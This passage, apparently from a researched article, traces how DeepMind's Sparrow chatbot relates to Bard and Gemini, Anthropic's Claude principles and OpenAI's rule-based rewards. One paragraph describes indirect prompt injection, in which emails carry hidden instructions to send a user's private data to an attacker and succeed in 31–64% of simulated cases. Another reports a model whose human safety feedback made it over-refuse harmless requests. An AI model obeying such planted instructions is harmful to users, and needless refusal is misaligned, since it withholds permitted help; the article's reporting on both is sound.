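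Newer outside results suggest attribution is still difficult, at least for video and sound. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could link individual claims to the right evidence in such material. Gemini 3 Pro did worse at this than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. When Gemini 3 Pro added citations after writing an answer, their precision ranged from roughly 40% to 65%, depending on the task and the kind of evidence.

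Adding citations afterwards helped with questions about what was happening in a recording. On questions that needed more reasoning, it made models more likely to invent visual evidence for steps they had worked out themselves. The set of instructions with the best attribution score in one comparison, 78.7, had only 60.0% accuracy, while another set reached 67.0% accuracy. Good citations and correct answers are separate goals, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull had already suggested. Training or prompting for one can hurt the other.

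### Cited evidence in Bard and Gemini

When Bard opened in March 2023, it did not normally show sources. According to Google's help pages, it would cite a web page if it quoted the page at length. Such a link credits the publisher but doesn't help a reader check an ordinary factual claim, as Sparrow's evidence was meant to do.

In September 2023 Google turned Bard's "Google it" button into a way to check answers. When a user pressed it, the software searched the web for content related to individual statements. It highlighted statements in one colour if it found similar content, and in another if it found differing content or nothing relevant. The user could click a highlighted statement to see what the search had found.

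Bard's button was closer to Sparrow in purpose, but the search still came after the answer, as in LaMDA, and carried the same risk of seeming to confirm a mistake. The button could flag possible disagreement, which Sparrow's users had to notice for themselves, but Bard's users had to press it before it showed them anything.

Google trained experimental versions of Gemini 1.0 Pro to use search and other tools while writing an answer. The model wrote code that called the tool, software ran the code, and the model read the result before continuing. Tool use raised accuracy on questions about recent events from 39.2% to 70.8%. Google later called Gemini 2.0 its first family of models trained to call tools such as Google Search "natively", or as a built-in ability. In October 2024, it also began offering developers "Grounding with Google Search", which returns web sources with an answer and indicates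 which parts of the answer they support.

Here the sequence is essentially Sparrow's, with the search before the answer. The differences are mostly in scale and presentation.

| | Sparrow | Gemini with search |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | One for each reply with evidence | Several if needed, with follow-up queries |
| Evidence for one answer | One passage of up to 500 characters | Can combine several sources |
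| What the reader sees | The passage beside the reply | Usually links to sources |
| Checking by the model | None after writing the reply | Gemini 2.5 can search again to verify facts |

Gemini can handle questions that no single page answers, which Sparrow could not. But with Gemini, a reader has to open a link and find the relevant sentence, while Sparrow displayed the passage itself. Sparrow's display was arguably better for short factual questions, though it would quickly become unreadable for an answer based on ten pages.

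Web pages sometimes led Sparrow to break its rules by accident. An attacker can also hide instructions in text the model reads, a risk DeepMind did not study in Sparrow. Google tested this on Gemini with emails containing instructions to send a user's private information to the attacker. Even after Google had trained Gemini 2.5 Pro to resist, the best attack of each of three types succeeded in 31% to 64% of 500 simulated cases. Web pages found through search could contain the same kind of instruction.

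### Where Google credits Sparrow

The one documented link is that Google reused part of Sparrow's evaluation to test Gemini 1.0 for stereotypes, an area where Sparrow had done badly. Google used Winogender, Winobias and BBQ, "following the same setup as in Glaese et al. (2022)", and scored the answers with the same kind of bias measure.

Gemini's average bias on BBQ stayed close to zero, compared with 0.10 for Sparrow after reinforcement learning. Google noticed that accuracy on most of these bias tests soon approached 99%, and suggested that more capable models might make fewer such mistakes. It also warned that the tests were becoming too easy and covered only common stereotypes and two genders. Near-perfect scores are not good evidence that a chatbot is free of bias in ordinary conversation.

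Whoever wrote that part of the report knew the Sparrow paper and credited it when they used its set-up. If Google had also copied Sparrow's rule model or rules directly, a citation in the section on training would have been natural. Its absence is only weak evidence against direct copying, because different people probably wrote different sections, and a company has less reason to credit its own earlier work than a competitor's.

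### Inheritance or common ancestry

Sparrow and Gemini may both have taken the methods they share from earlier systems. InstructGPT used human comparisons and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and showed raters the passages it relied on. LaMDA had written safety objectives, a classifier that filtered replies, and access to outside sources. All three were public before September 2022. Glaese and colleagues discuss them as related work and acknowledge that Sparrow's rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives.

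A feature is good evidence of inheritance only if it would be unlikely without it. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the feature = odds before × (chance of the feature if Google drew on Sparrow / chance of the feature if it did not)

Suppose the odds that Gemini's training drew on Sparrow start at even. Nearly every major chatbot had a preference model by 2023, so Gemini would almost certainly have had one either way. Using invented figures, if the chance of having one was 99% with Sparrow's influence and 98% without it, finding one hardly changes the odds. A separate grader for written criteria was less common. If the chances for that were 80% and 50%, finding one would raise the odds to 1.6 to 1, or a probability of about 62%. That is some evidence of influence, but it leaves plenty of room for other explanations.

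Stronger evidence would be a detail that two teams would be unlikely to choose independently, such as the same rule in nearly the same words, Sparrow's unusual formula for combining rule scores, or the reuse of its ratings. Google's reports contain none of these. In them, Google credits OpenAI and Anthropic for the basic training, LaMDA for balancing several goals at once, and Constitutional AI for safety examples.

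The Sparrow and Gemini teams also both used a 2021 DeepMind survey of the risks of language models, led by Laura Weidinger, to identify possible harms. Some similarities in what the two teams worried about could come from that survey, even if nobody on Gemini consulted Sparrow's rules.

The Gemini reports omit most of the information needed to determine whether Gemini's training used Sparrow's methods or data. Google does not publish the instructions it gave raters, the number of comparisons, the Critic's rubrics or the origin of individual datasets. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how open AI companies are, gave Google a zero for disclosing how it acquires its data. Google had answered that it used "most of these industry methods" and repeated its general description of the training data. That data could include the preferences collected for Sparrow, or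 Google could have discarded them as too narrow and too old.

### Sparrow's rules at Anthropic

Sparrow's influence is much more clearly documented at Anthropic. In May 2023, Anthropic published the principles it used to train its chatbot Claude and named DeepMind's Sparrow rules among their sources, along with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

DeepMind had written Sparrow's rules as prohibitions, such as one against using stereotypes, and asked people whether a reply broke them. Anthropic turned them into instructions for comparing two replies, such as choosing the one with fewer stereotypes. Another instruction, based on Sparrow's rule against forming a relationship with the user, was to choose the reply less intended to build one. A model made the comparisons instead of human raters.

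For Gemini's safety training, Google borrowed the procedure from Anthropic's Constitutional AI but replaced the principles with its own policies. Although Claude's constitution drew on Sparrow, any wording from Sparrow would have been removed along with those principles.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues built on Sparrow's method more directly. They call Sparrow the work most related to theirs and compare their separate rules with its approach. None of the ten researchers had worked on Sparrow, so Sparrow's published paper was enough for a competitor to use the idea.

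They wanted to avoid two problems with human feedback. Safety policies change, and each change can make old ratings useless. Raters also fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one experiment, some raters judging replies to people in distress favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Their method works as follows.

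1. Researchers divide a policy into simple statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language".
2. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
3. The researchers generate replies of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, a preachy one and one that gives the forbidden information.
4. They find weights for the statements that put these replies in the right order.
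5. During reinforcement learning, they add the weighted total to the ordinary preference score.

The formula for a reply *c* to a prompt *p* is

R_total(p, c) = R_preference(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

where each φ is a feature of the reply, usually the probability that one statement is true, and each *w* is its weight.

The weights address a weakness in Sparrow, where averaging over many rules could hide one serious violation. If the preference model scores a reply with dangerous instructions three points above a polite refusal, a weight of −5 on the statement "contains forbidden content" puts the dangerous reply two points behind, however many harmless statements are also on the list. Mu and colleagues list fitting the reward to rank replies correctly as one of their differences from Sparrow.

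The other main difference is the amount of human work. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the instructions for the grading model, while DeepMind had collected more than 14,000 adversarial conversations. On a score that combines safety with usefulness, their method reached 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 91.7 for one trained with human safety feedback. The last model scored lowest because the human feedback had made it refuse too many harmless requests.

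Gemini 2.5's Critic is more like OpenAI's system than like Sparrow, because it also uses a prompted model and written criteria in place of a trained rule model. OpenAI had published its paper by November 2024, months before the Gemini 2.5 report. Google doesn't cite that paper either, so the Critic could be based on Sparrow, on OpenAI's work or on neither.

Both companies have since changed their approach. In December 2024 OpenAI described "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude. Sparrow's rules were short because a human rater had to understand each one quickly and without context, but a model that can read and apply a long document doesn't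 need short rules.
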